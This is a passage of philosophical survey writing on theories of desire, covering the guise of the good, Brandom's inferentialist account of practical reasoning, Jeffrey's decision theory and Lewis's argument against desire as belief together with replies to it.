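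The other concession concerns desires that create their own reasons. Stephen Schiffer distinguished wanting something because one finds it desirable from wanting something that is desirable only because one wants it, such as scratching an itchy nose. Platts illustrates the difference by asking why anyone should prefer satisfying a desire to losing it. The young Augustine prayed for chastity, "but not yet", because he wanted his lust satisfied and not cured. If a pill removed a father's desire for his children to do well, they might do worse without his help. If a pill removed an itch along with the desire to scratch, the person would lose at most the pleasure of scratching. Even so, the claim that scratching will bring pleasure or relief is objective, and others can understand from it what the person sees in scratching.

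Platts holds that a fully fledged human desire requires the person to have some conception of its object as desirable, even if they cannot yet put that conception into words. This distinguishes such desires from mere drives. If the gods inject Sisyphus with an urge to roll stones, he has the urge without any conception of rolling them as desirable. Platts says it is a mistake even to call this urge irrational, because it has no propositional content that could be reasonable or unreasonable.

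The man in despair is a problem for this way of distinguishing desires from drives. Like the Sisyphus who wants to placate the gods, he adjusts what he does to what he believes. If he read that breaking plates was good therapy, he would stop, and he might look for something more pointless to do. By Platts's test, he has a real desire with a content, not a drive. But he is guided by a conception of the action as worthless. Platts could place him in the halfway house and say that he responds to something desirable which he cannot yet describe. That may be true of many people who smash things, but nothing in Velleman's description supports it. The example suggests that a desire needs *some* conception of its object to connect it with the person's beliefs, but that the conception need not be favourable.

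### Boswell's dilemma

Platts asks whether others can understand what a person does, whereas Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, asks whether the person can understand it himself. Boswell begins with a man called Dave, who was walking down a quiet street one night when he saw a car coming. It seemed to Dave that he should kneel in front of it, and he did. The car stopped just in time. When the driver asked what he was doing, Dave had no idea, and he still had none about 25 years later.

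Boswell thinks that anyone who acts for a reason of his own must find the action intelligible, and Dave did not find his kneeling intelligible. The guise of the good seems to explain this requirement, because an action makes sense to someone who sees good in it. Yet Dave thought that he should kneel, and this didn't make kneeling intelligible to him. Kieran Setiya had made a similar objection. If a woman drinks coffee because she loves Sophocles, hearing that she considers this a reason doesn't make her any easier to understand.

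Boswell replies that the person must see a *specific* kind of good. If the woman thinks that drinking coffee honours Sophocles, she has odd ideas about honour, but one can see what she is after. This reply saves the guise of the good but causes trouble for philosophers who put the good into the attitude. Boswell counts Sergio Tenenbaum and Karl Schafer among them. On the simplest form of their view, every desire presents its object as good in the same general way, and that is no more specific than Dave's "should". They might make the good more specific in two ways, and Boswell argues that neither works:

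- They might say that an appetite presents a pudding *as tasty*. But tastiness is a property of puddings, so the person takes the pudding to be tasty, and the good has moved from the attitude into the content.
- They might say, as Tenenbaum does, that a person desires things from a certain perspective. Sue throws stones at Ms. S's boat out of envy. This explains her action to others, but Sue may not know that she is envious. She may think only that Ms. S needs taking down a peg. Her envy then doesn't make the action intelligible *to her*. If she is aware of a specific good, Boswell argues, it must be part of the content of her awareness.

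Schafer objected to putting goodness into the content because the same reasoning would put truth into the content of every belief, which leads to a regress. Boswell answers that truth is a special case. Tastiness is a property of things like puddings, and danger of things like dogs, but truth is a property of propositions and other representations. "As true" can therefore describe how a believer holds a proposition without adding anything to it.

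If the dilemma succeeds, defenders of the good must return to the position that Velleman attacked with the example of the child. Boswell hopes to escape that objection by holding that a desire or emotion can have evaluative content without evaluative concepts. A child can see a shade of green for which she has no concept, and perhaps she can find a dog dangerous in the same way. This is plausible for danger and tastiness, but less clear for something like honouring a dead playwright.

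The argument also assumes that only an apparent good can make an action intelligible to the person who does it. A girl may eat a pudding because it is sweet, and sweetness is part of the content of her thought without being a value. Boswell would compare her with a man who spray-paints his left shoe so that it will weigh slightly more than the right one. His action is baffling even though he knows what it will achieve. But the two cases may differ only because people commonly enjoy sweetness and don't care whether one shoe is heavier. Velleman's man in despair understands his own action through his mood, which is what Dave lacked. Boswell's dilemma is therefore a serious problem for those who place the good in the attitude, but it gives Velleman no reason to bring the good back into his account of desire.

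### Desires as beliefs about reasons

Gregory holds that the value is part of a desire's content and that the attitude is belief. According to his *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, to desire to do something is to believe that one has a normative reason to do it. Wanting to read Asimov's *Foundation*, for example, is believing that one has a reason to read it, perhaps that it will be fun.

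The theory explains why people can reason about what they want. A woman who is asked whether she would like a spare plane ticket to China thinks about the sights, the food and the weather, which are reasons for and against going. The theory also explains how a belief about what one ought to do can motivate even if only desires motivate, since the belief *is* a desire. As in Margaret Little's proposal, one state has two contents. The woman regards it as true that she has a reason to go to China, and she regards her going there as to be made true.

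Gregory distinguishes the feeling of hunger from the desire to eat, which answers the apparent counterexample that hunger arises whether or not there is any reason to eat. Someone on a religious fast may feel hungry without wanting to eat, and a polite guest may want to eat without feeling hungry. Weakness of will is another apparent counterexample. Sally knows that she has good reasons to stop smoking, but she keeps smoking. Gregory says that she does want to stop but can't motivate herself, since desires have the power to motivate but don't always do so, just as beer has the power to inebriate but doesn't always do so.

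A theory that speaks of reasons instead of goodness copes better with Velleman's examples. Milona's review of *Desire as Belief*, the book in which Gregory developed the theory in 2021, observes that Satan presumably finds reasons for being evil even if he doesn't think that evil is good. The man with the crockery also has a reason, by Velleman's own account. But Velleman's objection about children returns, because a two-year-old seems no more likely to have beliefs about reasons than beliefs about desirability. Gregory's answer about animals is that they have desire-like states, which approximate to human desires without having the same role in reasoning. Applied to a small child, this answer has the same cost as Archer's defence of Davidson. (David Lewis raised a separate objection from decision theory.)

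Gregory also argues against comparing desire to perception. When someone knows she is seeing an illusion, what it is rational for her to do depends on her beliefs, not on how things look. If desires were mere appearances of reasons, they too would make no difference to what it is rational to do, but Gregory thinks they do make a difference. Velleman would accept the conditional but deny that desires justify anything from the agent's own point of view.

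The hardest case for Gregory is a person who wants to do something he is sure he has no reason to do. Milona imagines a man who has been working in hot sun and feels strongly drawn to drink from a vat of red paint, because its colour and creamy texture remind him of a strawberry smoothie. He knows it would taste awful. If his inclination is a desire, Gregory has to say that the man believes he has a strong reason to drink the paint while being convinced that he has none. People do hold inconsistent beliefs, but this man doesn't seem confused. Gregory could say that the man is merely thirsty, but thirst is a bodily feeling, and the man is attracted to the look of this particular liquid. Milona thinks it misleadingly *appears* to the man that he has a reason to drink. Velleman could say, more simply, that the man regards drinking the paint as something to be made true, without judging that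 he should drink it.

### What ought to be

Lauria agrees with Velleman that desire is distinctive in how it represents its content. On Lauria's view, to desire *p* is to represent *p* as what ought to be. This "ought" concerns states of affairs, not what anyone should do. People can say that cancer ought not to exist without meaning that anyone has failed in a duty. A farmer who wants rain can therefore represent it as what ought to be even though he cannot control the weather.

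Lauria uses the difference between goodness and what ought to be to explain two features of desire. One is that desires tend to end when people take them to be satisfied. A person who knows that a friend is on her side can still be glad that he is, and so think it good. But if Sam ought to answer a question, he no longer ought to once he has answered it. General norms, such as the norm that people should respect one another, don't lapse in this way, and neither do general desires. The comparison between desires and norms therefore works even for the woman who wants to treat others with respect and believes that she already does.

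The other feature is that people explain desires by citing what someone finds good. Lauria once wanted a paper plane, and the desire becomes less mysterious when he adds that he finds paper planes beautiful. If the desire were the favourable evaluation itself, citing the evaluation would explain nothing. Lauria concludes that evaluations give rise to desires, which give rise to motivation. This conclusion counts against both Smith's dispositional definition and the guise of the good. Lauria also describes a Romeo who is no longer disposed to do anything but still wants Juliet to fare well, a case that resembles Swartzer's depressed patients.

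Lauria misleadingly classes Velleman with those who think that desire represents its object as good. Velleman accepts the word "good" only as another name for "to be made true". The two accounts are close, and they differ mainly over whether a desire can be correct or incorrect. Lauria says that a desire can be incorrect even when it is satisfied, as when a vicious man gets what he wants. Velleman thinks that regarding something as to be made true does not in itself involve trying to get anything right. Lauria also holds that every desire depends on a favourable evaluation, so that creatures who evaluated nothing would want nothing. This places the good in what produces the desire rather than in the desire itself. Satan, as Velleman reads him, is a counterexample to the claim that desire depends on favourable evaluation too, because he wants evil without finding anything good in it.

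## Brandom on practical reasoning without desires as premises

In the story of the watch, a desire and a belief together lead a man to look at his wrist. Davidson at first hoped to explain intentional action using only such pairs, without treating intention as a further kind of state. In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning* (1998), Brandom instead starts with belief and intention and tries to explain desire in terms of them. If he is right, a person can reason her way to an action without using any desire as a premise, and the sentence "I want to stay dry" plays a different role from the one Davidson gave it. The paper is also the second chapter of *Articulating Reasons* and condenses part of chapter 4 of *Making It Explicit*.

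### Intention on the model of belief

Brandom replaces belief with doxastic commitment and intention with practical commitment, which is a commitment to make something true by acting. A woman who intends to put a ball through a hoop has to know what must be true for her to succeed, so her intention has the same content as a possible claim. This is why Brandom thinks one can explain reasoning from claims to claims without mentioning action, but can't explain practical reasoning without mentioning claims.

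Practical commitments also entail some further commitments and exclude others. If someone can score only by jumping, her commitment to scoring commits her to jumping. A father who intends to be at the airport at ten tomorrow and at his son's rowing practice at the same time can't be entitled to both commitments. Unlike someone who makes a promise, someone who forms an intention owes it to nobody and can change her mind without penalty, as she can about a claim.

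Acting on a commitment takes a further ability, which Brandom explains by comparing it with perception. Someone who can recognise red things responds reliably to them by acknowledging that they are red. Someone who can act responds reliably to acknowledging a practical commitment by making its content true. In action, the acknowledgement causes a change in the world instead of being caused by the world. Both abilities depend on the circumstances, such as good light for judging colours or a dry floor for jumping.

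The woman may acknowledge the commitment long before she acts, as when she decides in the morning to practise in the afternoon. She is a reliable agent if such decisions tend to turn into "I shall jump now" when the time comes. In other cases she acknowledges the commitment by jumping. Kant defined a rational will as the ability to derive actions from conceptions of laws. Brandom keeps this definition but replaces the conception of a law with the acknowledgement of a commitment.

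Brandom rejects Davidson's claim that whoever acts with an intention acts for a reason, because people can have commitments to which they are not entitled. On his account, someone acts intentionally if she acknowledges a practical commitment in acting, or acts because she has acknowledged one. She acts *with* reasons if she is entitled to the commitment, and *for* reasons if good reasoning led her to acknowledge it. A man who picks up his umbrella out of habit on a wet morning acts with a reason, since he could defend what he did, but no reasoning led him to do it. Dave, who knelt in front of a car and never knew why, seems to have acted intentionally with no reason at all. Brandom can allow such cases as long as they are rare, because he attributes practical commitments only to people whose behaviour mostly makes sense.

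Brandom explains weakness of will by distinguishing "shall" from "should". Someone who says "I shall stop smoking" acknowledges a practical commitment, in the way that normally leads to action. If she instead says "I should stop smoking", she attributes that commitment to herself, much as her doctor might attribute it to her, and she may go on smoking. Brandom finds this no more mysterious than a person making two incompatible claims.

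### The umbrella, the necktie and the gossip

Brandom's main examples are short pieces of reasoning in which "shall" marks the conclusion as an intention and not a prediction:

- Only opening my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open it.
- I am a bank employee going to work, so I shall wear a necktie.
- Repeating the gossip would harm someone and serve no purpose, so I shall not repeat it.

For Davidson, each of these is an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise. The missing premises might be "I want to stay dry", "Bank employees are required to wear neckties" and "One ought not to harm anyone to no purpose". A strict Humean would add that the arguments about the necktie and the gossip are still incomplete with these premises added, because the dress code gives the clerk no reason to act unless he wants to meet his obligations, or at least to keep his job.

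Brandom thinks nothing is missing from the examples. He treats them as material inferences, like the one about Pittsburgh and Princeton. On his view, the sentences Davidson adds are statements that someone endorses a whole pattern of such inferences.

| Sentence | Pattern of inference it endorses | Whose reasoning it covers |
|---|---|---|
| "I want to stay dry." | From "Only doing *X* will keep me dry" to "I shall do *X*" | The speaker's |
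| "Bank employees are required to wear neckties." | From "I am a bank employee going to work" to "I shall wear a necktie" | Every bank employee's |
| "One ought not to harm anyone to no purpose." | From "Doing *X* would harm someone to no purpose" to "I shall not do *X*" | Everyone's |

A preference for staying dry supports many inferences with a common outcome. Someone who accepts the umbrella inference should also accept that if only standing under the awning will keep her dry, she shall stand there, and that if only staying in the car will keep her dry, she shall stay in the car. Accepting the necktie inference doesn't commit a clerk to other inferences in this way. He may also conclude that he shall comb his hair, or that he shall not come to work dressed as a clown, but he needs other bank rules to do so.

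The patterns also differ in what a scorekeeper must consider. Ben has to ask what Ann prefers to decide whether the umbrella inference is a good one for her. But he only has to believe that a new clerk works for the bank to decide that the man has a reason to wear a necktie. Ben will say this even if the clerk has forgotten that he starts today. Brandom doesn't think these patterns are the only ones. He objects that Humeans try to fit every reason for action into the umbrella pattern, and Kantians into the gossip pattern.

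In practical reasoning, words such as "want", "required" and "ought" turn an inference that people already make into a claim that others can question, as "if" does in reasoning about facts. Someone who always heads for the nearest awning when it rains already accepts inferences from what will keep her dry to what she should do. When she says that she wants to stay dry, she states that she accepts them, and a friend can ask why staying dry matters so much, or remind her that she also wants to see the end of the match.

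The comparison suggests an argument against the missing premise. Even if the reasoner adds "I want to stay dry", no rule of formal logic takes her from a claim about her wants and a claim about umbrellas to an intention. That step would be a material inference too. If she can take it without another premise, it is unclear why she could not have taken the original step without the premise about her wants. Davidson later connected such claims to intentions by treating an intention as a judgement that an action is desirable, or ought to be done. Brandom objects that this is circular unless Davidson can explain what such words mean, since the table above is supposed to explain their meaning.

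### People who like getting wet, and people who don't care

The obvious objection is that the umbrella inference is good only for someone who wants to stay dry, so it seems to depend on that desire. Brandom imagines a man with "the Gene Kelly desire to sing and dance in the rain", who can know that only his umbrella will keep him dry and still sensibly leave it shut.

Brandom replies that the example shows only that a *contrary* desire would spoil the inference. That would show that the desire to stay dry was a hidden premise only if adding a premise could never turn a good inference into a bad one. Outside mathematics and fundamental physics, added premises do this constantly. If someone strikes a dry, well-made match, it will light. If the match is also in a very strong electromagnetic field, it won't. If it is also inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that shields it from the field,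 it will light, unless someone has pumped the oxygen out of the room.

Nobody who strikes a match reasons from the premise that there is no electromagnetic field around it, and nobody could list in advance everything that might interfere. In Brandom's view, speakers use the phrase "other things being equal" to warn listeners that more information could undermine the inference, not as shorthand for such a list.

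This is a good answer to the argument from Gene Kelly, who likes getting wet, but a man who doesn't care whether he is wet or dry is a harder case for Brandom. He has no desire to get wet, but learning that only an umbrella will keep him dry still gives him no reason to open one. The inference seems to need a desire to stay dry, not just the absence of a desire to get wet.

Even so, an inference may depend on something that isn't one of its premises. A match can't light without oxygen, but people who strike matches don't reason from the premise that the room contains oxygen. The inference might depend on the desire to stay dry in the same way. Brandom's theory implies that the inference isn't good for the indifferent man, because anyone who takes it to be good for him attributes to him a preference for staying dry. So Brandom and the Humean agree about who has a reason to open an umbrella.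 But the Humean thinks the desire is a separate state that makes the inference good for that person, whereas Brandom thinks that to have the desire is to be committed to the inference.

The comparison with conditionals is weakest here, because the indifferent man makes no mistake in rejecting the umbrella inference, whereas someone who denies that rain will make the streets wet is mistaken. Also, if Ann's wanting to stay dry consists only in her commitment to the pattern, she seems to get a reason to open her umbrella just by committing herself to opening it.

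Brandom partly meets this worry in *What Do Expressions of Preference Express?* (2001), which discusses the philosopher David Gauthier's view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a preference gives someone a reason only if it is stable under experience and reflection. On Brandom's version, Ann has to work out what acting on her preference would lead to and whether it conflicts with her other commitments. She is entitled to act on the preference only if she still endorses it afterwards. Brandom gives the example of a voter who says he prefers electing the city council by districts, but would probably change his mind if he looked into it. That voter hasn't yet endorsed anything. The indifferent man hasn't either, so he gets no reason, while Ann gets hers from a commitment that has survived some scrutiny. But the scrutiny only compares her commitments with one another and with her beliefs, so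 a perfectly coherent set of silly preferences would pass.

If the clerk would love to be sacked, his wish may outweigh the dress code. Brandom points out that it doesn't follow that the dress code gave a reason only to clerks who want to keep their jobs, as the match example shows. But Brandom and the strict Humean disagree about a clerk who simply doesn't care about the bank's rules. Brandom thinks this clerk has a reason to wear a necktie, and the strict Humean thinks he has none. The match example rebuts one argument for including a desire as a missing premise, but it doesn't show that a rule can give a reason to someone who doesn't care about it.

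### Whether "want" can work like "if"

*Articulating Reasons* made Brandom's thesis about desire widely known. *Brandom on practical reason* (*Philosophical Quarterly*, 2003) calls the thesis untenable. It argues that words for pro-attitudes have the wrong grammar to make inferences explicit, and that ordinary logical words already do this in both practical and theoretical reasoning.

"If" joins two sentences, the premise and the conclusion of the inference that the speaker endorses. In the umbrella example, "I want to stay dry" mentions neither the umbrella nor opening it. "If only opening my umbrella will keep me dry, I shall open it" looks much more like a statement of the inference. Brandom can answer that this conditional covers one inference, while the desire also covers inferences involving the awning and the car. But logical words can express generality too, as in "If there is only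 one way for me to stay dry, I shall take it, whatever it is."

That sentence expresses a settled plan, so it doesn't mean quite the same as "I want to stay dry". A person can want to stay dry while intending to get soaked for the sake of something better. Brandom would add "in the absence of competing commitments", which weakens the plan to something closer to a desire. But then a speaker could state the whole pattern without using the word "want", much as the article recommends. Brandom can still keep his claim about what a person does in saying that she wants something, but the claim that she needs a special vocabulary to do it is harder to defend.

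The article also objects that the thesis distorts conditional statements. A speaker who says "If I want to stay dry, I should take an umbrella" uses the words "I want to stay dry" without endorsing any pattern of reasoning about staying dry. Brandom could begin to reply that "if" raises the same difficulty. A person can say "If it's true that the streets will be wet if it rains, I'll wear boots" without endorsing the inference from rain to wet streets. Anyone who thinks that conditionals express endorsement of inferences already has to explain what they contribute to longer sentences, and that explanation might also cover statements about wants.

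### Desires in the background

Many Humeans, including Smith, never supposed that people reason from premises about their own desires. He and Philip Pettit argued in *Backgrounding Desire* (1990) that a desire can play two parts in a decision. It is in the background if it belongs to the motivating reason that produces the decision, and in the foreground if the agent believes she has the desire and takes the fact that an option would satisfy it as a reason for choosing that option. They held that there is always a desire in the background but often none in the foreground. For example, a woman caught in a shower thinks about the rain, her umbrella and her good coat, but seldom about her desires.

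Smith can therefore accept the umbrella inference as a complete record of what the reasoner thinks. Brandom's theory also allows for something very like a background desire. A person who endorses the pattern of inference and reasons by it is ready to open an umbrella, stand under an awning or stay in the car, depending on which she believes will keep her dry. That readiness is a disposition to do what she believes will keep her dry, which is how Smith defined the desire to stay dry.

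Smith's definition seems to fit the clerk as well. If he has no necktie and believes he can get one at the station, he will stop there. Smith would therefore say he wants to wear a necktie to the bank. Brandom would not call this a preference, because in following the rule the clerk treats it as binding on his colleagues too, and a preference binds only the person who has it. Smith and Brandom could agree about everything the clerk is disposed to do and still classify his state differently.

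There is more room for disagreement about what produced the clerk's intention. Smith's argument about motivating reasons implies that the clerk's belief that he is a bank employee could not have moved him unless he already had a goal. Brandom thinks that a properly trained agent tends to respond to acknowledging an obligation by fulfilling it. Smith may say that the effect of this training is a desire. But then Brandom can accept that a desire is always in the background, since he never denied that training leaves people disposed to act.

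Pettit and Smith's distinction is less help in settling the argument with Davidson, which is about justification. Davidson gave the cook a premise about the desirability of a tastier stew because he wanted the cook's attitudes to show what counted in favour of adding sage. A desire that is only a background cause doesn't show this. For Brandom, the facts the agent reasons from, together with the goodness of the inference, are what count in favour of the action. Gauthier and other theorists who trace every justification back to preferences disagree, but a background desire doesn't support their view. Smith doesn't obviously agree with them, since he allows that reason might require people to have certain desires.

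Desires do sometimes serve as premises. A man may reason that his craving for a cigarette is ruining his concentration, so he will smoke one and get back to work. Here "I want a cigarette" describes his condition, as "I have a headache" would. Brandom has to allow that the same words can report a fact in one piece of reasoning and endorse a pattern of inference in another. *Inferentialism and Practical Reason* (2002), a dissertation that builds on Sellars and Brandom, similarly separates cases in which an agent's reasons are facts from cases in which they are practical attitudes.

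### What a desire is about

Someone who says she prefers Bach to Brahms commits herself, other things being equal, to choosing Bach when she has the choice. Brandom spells out this commitment as a pattern of reasoning. Suppose doing *X* is necessary and sufficient for outcome *A*, doing *Y* is necessary and sufficient for outcome *B*, and she can't do both. If she prefers *A* to *B* and has no competing commitments, she is to do *X*. A desire is a preference with only one outcome mentioned, so wanting to listen to Bach is, other things being equal, preferring to listen to Bach rather than not.

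A preference gets its content from the outcomes it concerns. If outcome *A* is incompatible with outcome *B*, a commitment to choosing *A* is incompatible with a commitment to choosing *B*. If *A* entails *C*, anyone committed to choosing *A* is also committed to choosing *C*. Claims describe these outcomes, and claims have their content through inference.

This lets Brandom explain how the content of a desire can fit so exactly into the content of a belief, as it does for the man with the watch. The man's desire to know the time is a commitment to reasoning from beliefs like "Looking at my watch will result in my knowing the time" to intentions like "I shall look at my watch". His desire and his belief share a content because every belief of this kind includes the claim "I know the time".

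The account also handles the case of Trina, who wants a tree planted to hide her neighbour's statue and turns down a bonsai. Her desire commits her to the inference from "Only a phone call to the nursery will get a tree planted" to "I shall phone the nursery". Adding the premise that the nursery has only bonsais defeats the inference. Brandom doesn't need to read "tall" into what she said, because he allows that added premises can defeat a practical inference. But he still needs to say what would *satisfy* her desire, and a pattern of inference with indefinitely many exceptions doesn't give a neat answer.

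The principle about entailment seems to fail for the patient who wants to die quickly but doesn't want to die. Treating desires as comparisons helps. She prefers a quick death to a slow one, so if she has to choose between them, she is committed to choosing an outcome in which she dies, but it doesn't follow that she prefers dying to living.

Wants that no action could serve are more of a problem for Brandom. A farmer who wants rain can at least endorse the inference from "Only seeding the clouds will make it rain" to "I shall seed the clouds", though he may never have the chance to use it. A mother who wants her son to have arrived safely last night knows that she can't do anything about it now. Her want has a definite content, but no practical reasoning goes with it. Brandom might say that she is committed to what she would have chosen had the choice been hers, or he might class her attitude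 with hopes and look for the role of hoping outside practical reasoning. Smith's original definition has the same difficulty with her case. His later one works better, since she would certainly be pleased to think that her son was safe.

Brandom separates what people are committed to choosing from what they are disposed to choose, so he can describe several cases that are difficult for a purely dispositional theory. A smoker who says that she prefers not to smoke, and lights another cigarette, has a commitment that she isn't disposed to keep. If her choices alone determined her preferences, she would prefer smoking, and there would be no weakness to explain. The depressed patients who want to do things but feel no motivation to do them may also have commitments without the matching dispositions, so we don't have to postulate a motivation too weak to detect.

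### Wanting without words

John goes out of his way to buy his newspaper at the stand with the mirrors, but he doesn't acknowledge this disposition. Brandom calls such preferences merely behavioural, and says that they are "rationally inert" because a preference can be a premise in deliberation only if the person can put it into words. A creature without language has only merely behavioural preferences. Brandom thinks a dog's beliefs get their content from the people who interpret it, and the dog can likewise want to reach a piece of meat only in a derivative sense.

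Smith's dispositions have no such requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies his theory to the desires of "people and other organisms". If the gate is shut, the dog may dig under the fence to get at the meat, and if the ground is frozen, it may look for a gap. The means change with the obstacles while the outcome stays the same, as in the example of the umbrella, the awning and the car.

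John's preference can fairly be called "rationally inert" if that means he can't cite it in deliberation. But it still combines with his beliefs to affect what he does. If he noticed that another stand had bigger mirrors, he would probably start going there, although he would give some other reason. Brandom can credit John with a definite content because John has the words for it and might one day admit what he is after. The dog can never make such an admission, but its behaviour calls for the same sort of explanation.

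Brandom's account of the smoker makes it harder to exclude the dog. He describes her as having incompatible commitments, one that she avows and another implicit in the choices she is disposed to make. If a disposition to choose were enough for an implicit commitment, the dog would have one too. So Brandom has to restrict implicit commitments to those who could acknowledge them, and the reason for this restriction comes from his theory of assertion, not from the smoker's choices.

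On Brandom's theory, a child's desire has a content of its own only once she can talk. Before then, she goes to the fridge when she wants milk, and looks on the table if the fridge is empty. Later she says "I want milk", and her parents can ask whether she means now or with her dinner, tell her that she can't have juice as well, and complain when she leaves the glass untouched. She has taken on a commitment that she didn't have before, as Brandom's theory predicts. But her search for milk was just as well organised before she could talk.

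## Goals in decision theory and in logics of agency

When a child finds the fridge empty and looks for milk on the table, Smith can say that she wants milk, and Brandom can say that she has not yet taken on a commitment to getting it. Unlike these accounts, decision theory uses numbers to measure how much she wants the milk and how sure she would have to be that it was fresh before she drank it.

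The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) gives the version of decision theory that best suits propositional attitudes. Leonard Savage's earlier theory attached probabilities to states of the world and values to outcomes. Jeffrey attached both to propositions, so a person can have a degree of belief and a degree of desire with the same content. For Jeffrey, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, or as David Lewis puts it in *Desire as belief II* (1996), a class of maximally specific possibilities.

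### The desirability of drinking milk

In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of *p* is the average value of the worlds in which *p* is true, weighted by their probability given *p*:

V(*p*) = Σ P(*w* | *p*) × V(*w*)

Suppose a woman thinks that if she drinks milk, there is a 0.9 probability that it will be fresh, which is worth 10 to her, and a 0.1 probability that it will be spoiled, which is worth −20. Then drinking milk has a desirability of

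(0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × −20) = 7.

If going without milk is worth 0, she will drink. She would be indifferent if the probability of fresh milk fell to two thirds, and below that she would not drink it.

This helps with Millie, who says she wants to drink milk but won't drink the spoiled milk in her refrigerator. The proposition that she drinks the milk in the refrigerator has a desirability of −20. The proposition that she drinks milk can still have a desirability of 7, because she knows she won't touch the spoiled milk, so any milk she does drink will probably come from somewhere else. The theory is therefore compatible with her wanting to drink milk, and it can also predict that she won't drink the spoiled milk, without adding "fresh" to the content of her desire.

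Desirability values do not determine what would *satisfy* Millie's desire for milk. If any outcome worth more than 0 satisfied it, fresh milk would pass, spoiled milk would fail, and slightly sour milk might just pass. But the value of a world depends on everything in it. A world in which Millie drank spoiled milk and then won the lottery would be worth a great deal to her, yet her desire for milk would be no better satisfied. These values also don't distinguish Millie from Portia, who is attracted to a Porsche but can't afford it. Buying the car and drinking the spoiled milk both have low desirability, though only buying the car is tempting.

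Jeffrey's usual choice of zero has a further consequence. He gives a desirability of 0 to what is certain to be true whatever happens, for example that it will either rain or not rain. For any *p*, it follows that

P(*p*) × V(*p*) + P(not-*p*) × V(not-*p*) = 0.

Suppose having milk is worth 20 more to someone than not having it. If she thinks she has an even chance of getting some, the desirability of having it is 10 and that of not having it is −10. If her confidence rises to 0.9, the figures become 2 and −18, so she has less to gain from learning that she will get milk and more to lose from learning that she won't. Once she is certain, the desirability of having it is 0, which fits the "death of desire" principle.

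### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Decision theory also offers a precise way to test whether desires are beliefs about what is good. Lewis attacked the view that they are in his 1988 paper *Desire as Belief*, which shares its title with Gregory's book. He begins with a case that his opponents might use against Humeans. A philosophy department must choose between Neiss, who is friendly and fair-minded, and Meane, who is unfriendly and unfair but slightly better at philosophy. An old friend of Neiss reluctantly votes for Meane because she believes this would be good. Her belief seems to have moved her against all her desires. Lewis answers that some desires are cold. Her wish to hire the best candidate may bring her no pleasure, but it is still a desire.

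His opponent thinks that her belief about the good does the work of this desire. Lewis turns the idea into an equation. For every proposition A, a rational person's desire for A equals her degree of belief that A is good:

V(A) = P(A is good)

Desirability here runs from 0 to 1 so that the two sides can match, and for simplicity goodness does not come in degrees.

Let A be the proposition that the department hires Meane, and suppose the voter is unsure whether this will happen and whether it would be good. A trusted colleague who knows the result then tells her only that if the department didn't hire Meane, it missed a good appointment. The remark rules out the last case in the table, and she divides its probability among the other cases in proportion to their existing probabilities.

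| Case | Probability before the remark | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| A, and A is good | 0.2 | 2/7 |
| A, and A is not good | 0.2 | 2/7 |
| Not A, and A is good | 0.3 | 3/7 |
| Not A, and A is not good | 0.3 | 0 |

Her belief that A is good rises from 0.5 to 5/7, or about 0.71. The desirability of A does not change, because it is an average over the worlds in which the department hires Meane, and the remark leaves the relative probabilities of those worlds the same. If she wanted A to degree 0.5 before, she still does, so her desire no longer matches her belief.

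The example starts with P(A is good) equal to P(A is good | A), since both are 0.5. Lewis argues that anyone who accepts the equation must always keep these two equal:

1. The desirability of A depends only on the worlds in which A is true and their relative probabilities.
2. Learning that A is true does not alter these, so it does not alter the desirability of A.
3. By the equation, it does not alter the belief that A is good either.
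4. So P(A is good | A) = P(A is good).

But the colleague's remark raises the right-hand side and leaves the left-hand side at 0.5. Except in trivial cases, where some of the four possibilities start with zero probability, nobody can keep the equation and also learn from evidence in the standard way, so Lewis gives up the equation.

Lewis's argument doesn't depend on the word "good". Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that the thesis leaves open which proposition is supposed to match the desire. So the argument also threatens Gregory's view if the strength of a desire is a person's confidence that she has a reason. Gregory could say that the desire's strength is instead how strong she takes the reason to be. But according to Robert Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, Lewis's result extends to versions in which goodness has degrees and desire matches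 the goodness a person expects. Stampe's view is safer because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, he treats a desire as an appearance of goodness, which a person can have without believing that the thing is good.

### Replies to Lewis

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, changes the equation slightly. The desire for A should equal the belief that A is good *given that A is true*:

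V(A) = P(A is good | A)

In the example both sides are 0.5 before and after the remark. The change is natural because someone who wants the department to hire Meane is thinking about what things will be like if it does, and the colleague has told her nothing about that.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs Lewis's answer. Lewis thinks Price's formula amounts to V(A) = P(G | A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. Rational people with the same initial probabilities and evidence would then all want the same things. That is an anti-Humean view, but Lewis was trying to refute a weaker anti-Humean view, on which such people could still want different things. Campbell defends a formula of the same shape, V(A) = P(H | A), where H is the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. Unlike G, H may vary from person to person.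 One member of the department might judge every outcome by whether the department's reputation improves, and another by whether its members get on. Campbell believes Price could make a similar reply.

Price's formula still raises a problem for anyone who wants to *identify* a desire with a belief. P(A is good | A) is a ratio of two probabilities, and no single proposition need have that ratio as its probability. The desire for A would then be a pattern in several beliefs rather than a belief with its own content. Campbell tries to save the original equation by arguing that, if it is true, "A is good" must always be exactly as probable as a good outcome is given A. The table would then be mistaken, because it treats A and "A is good" as logically independent. But Lewis had argued in 1976 that no proposition can always match a conditional probability in this way. Campbell acknowledges this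 objection and says that the 1976 result is controversial. Price's formula is safer than the original equation because it doesn't require such a proposition.

Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* (1997), suggest measuring desire by causal decision theory, which weights each world by how probable it would be if A were brought about, whereas Jeffrey weights worlds by how probable they are given the news that A. The two methods disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take only a closed box or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. Taking only the closed box would be good news, but it can't affect what is already inside. On the causal method, learning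 that A is true can change the desirability of A, so the second step of Lewis's argument fails.

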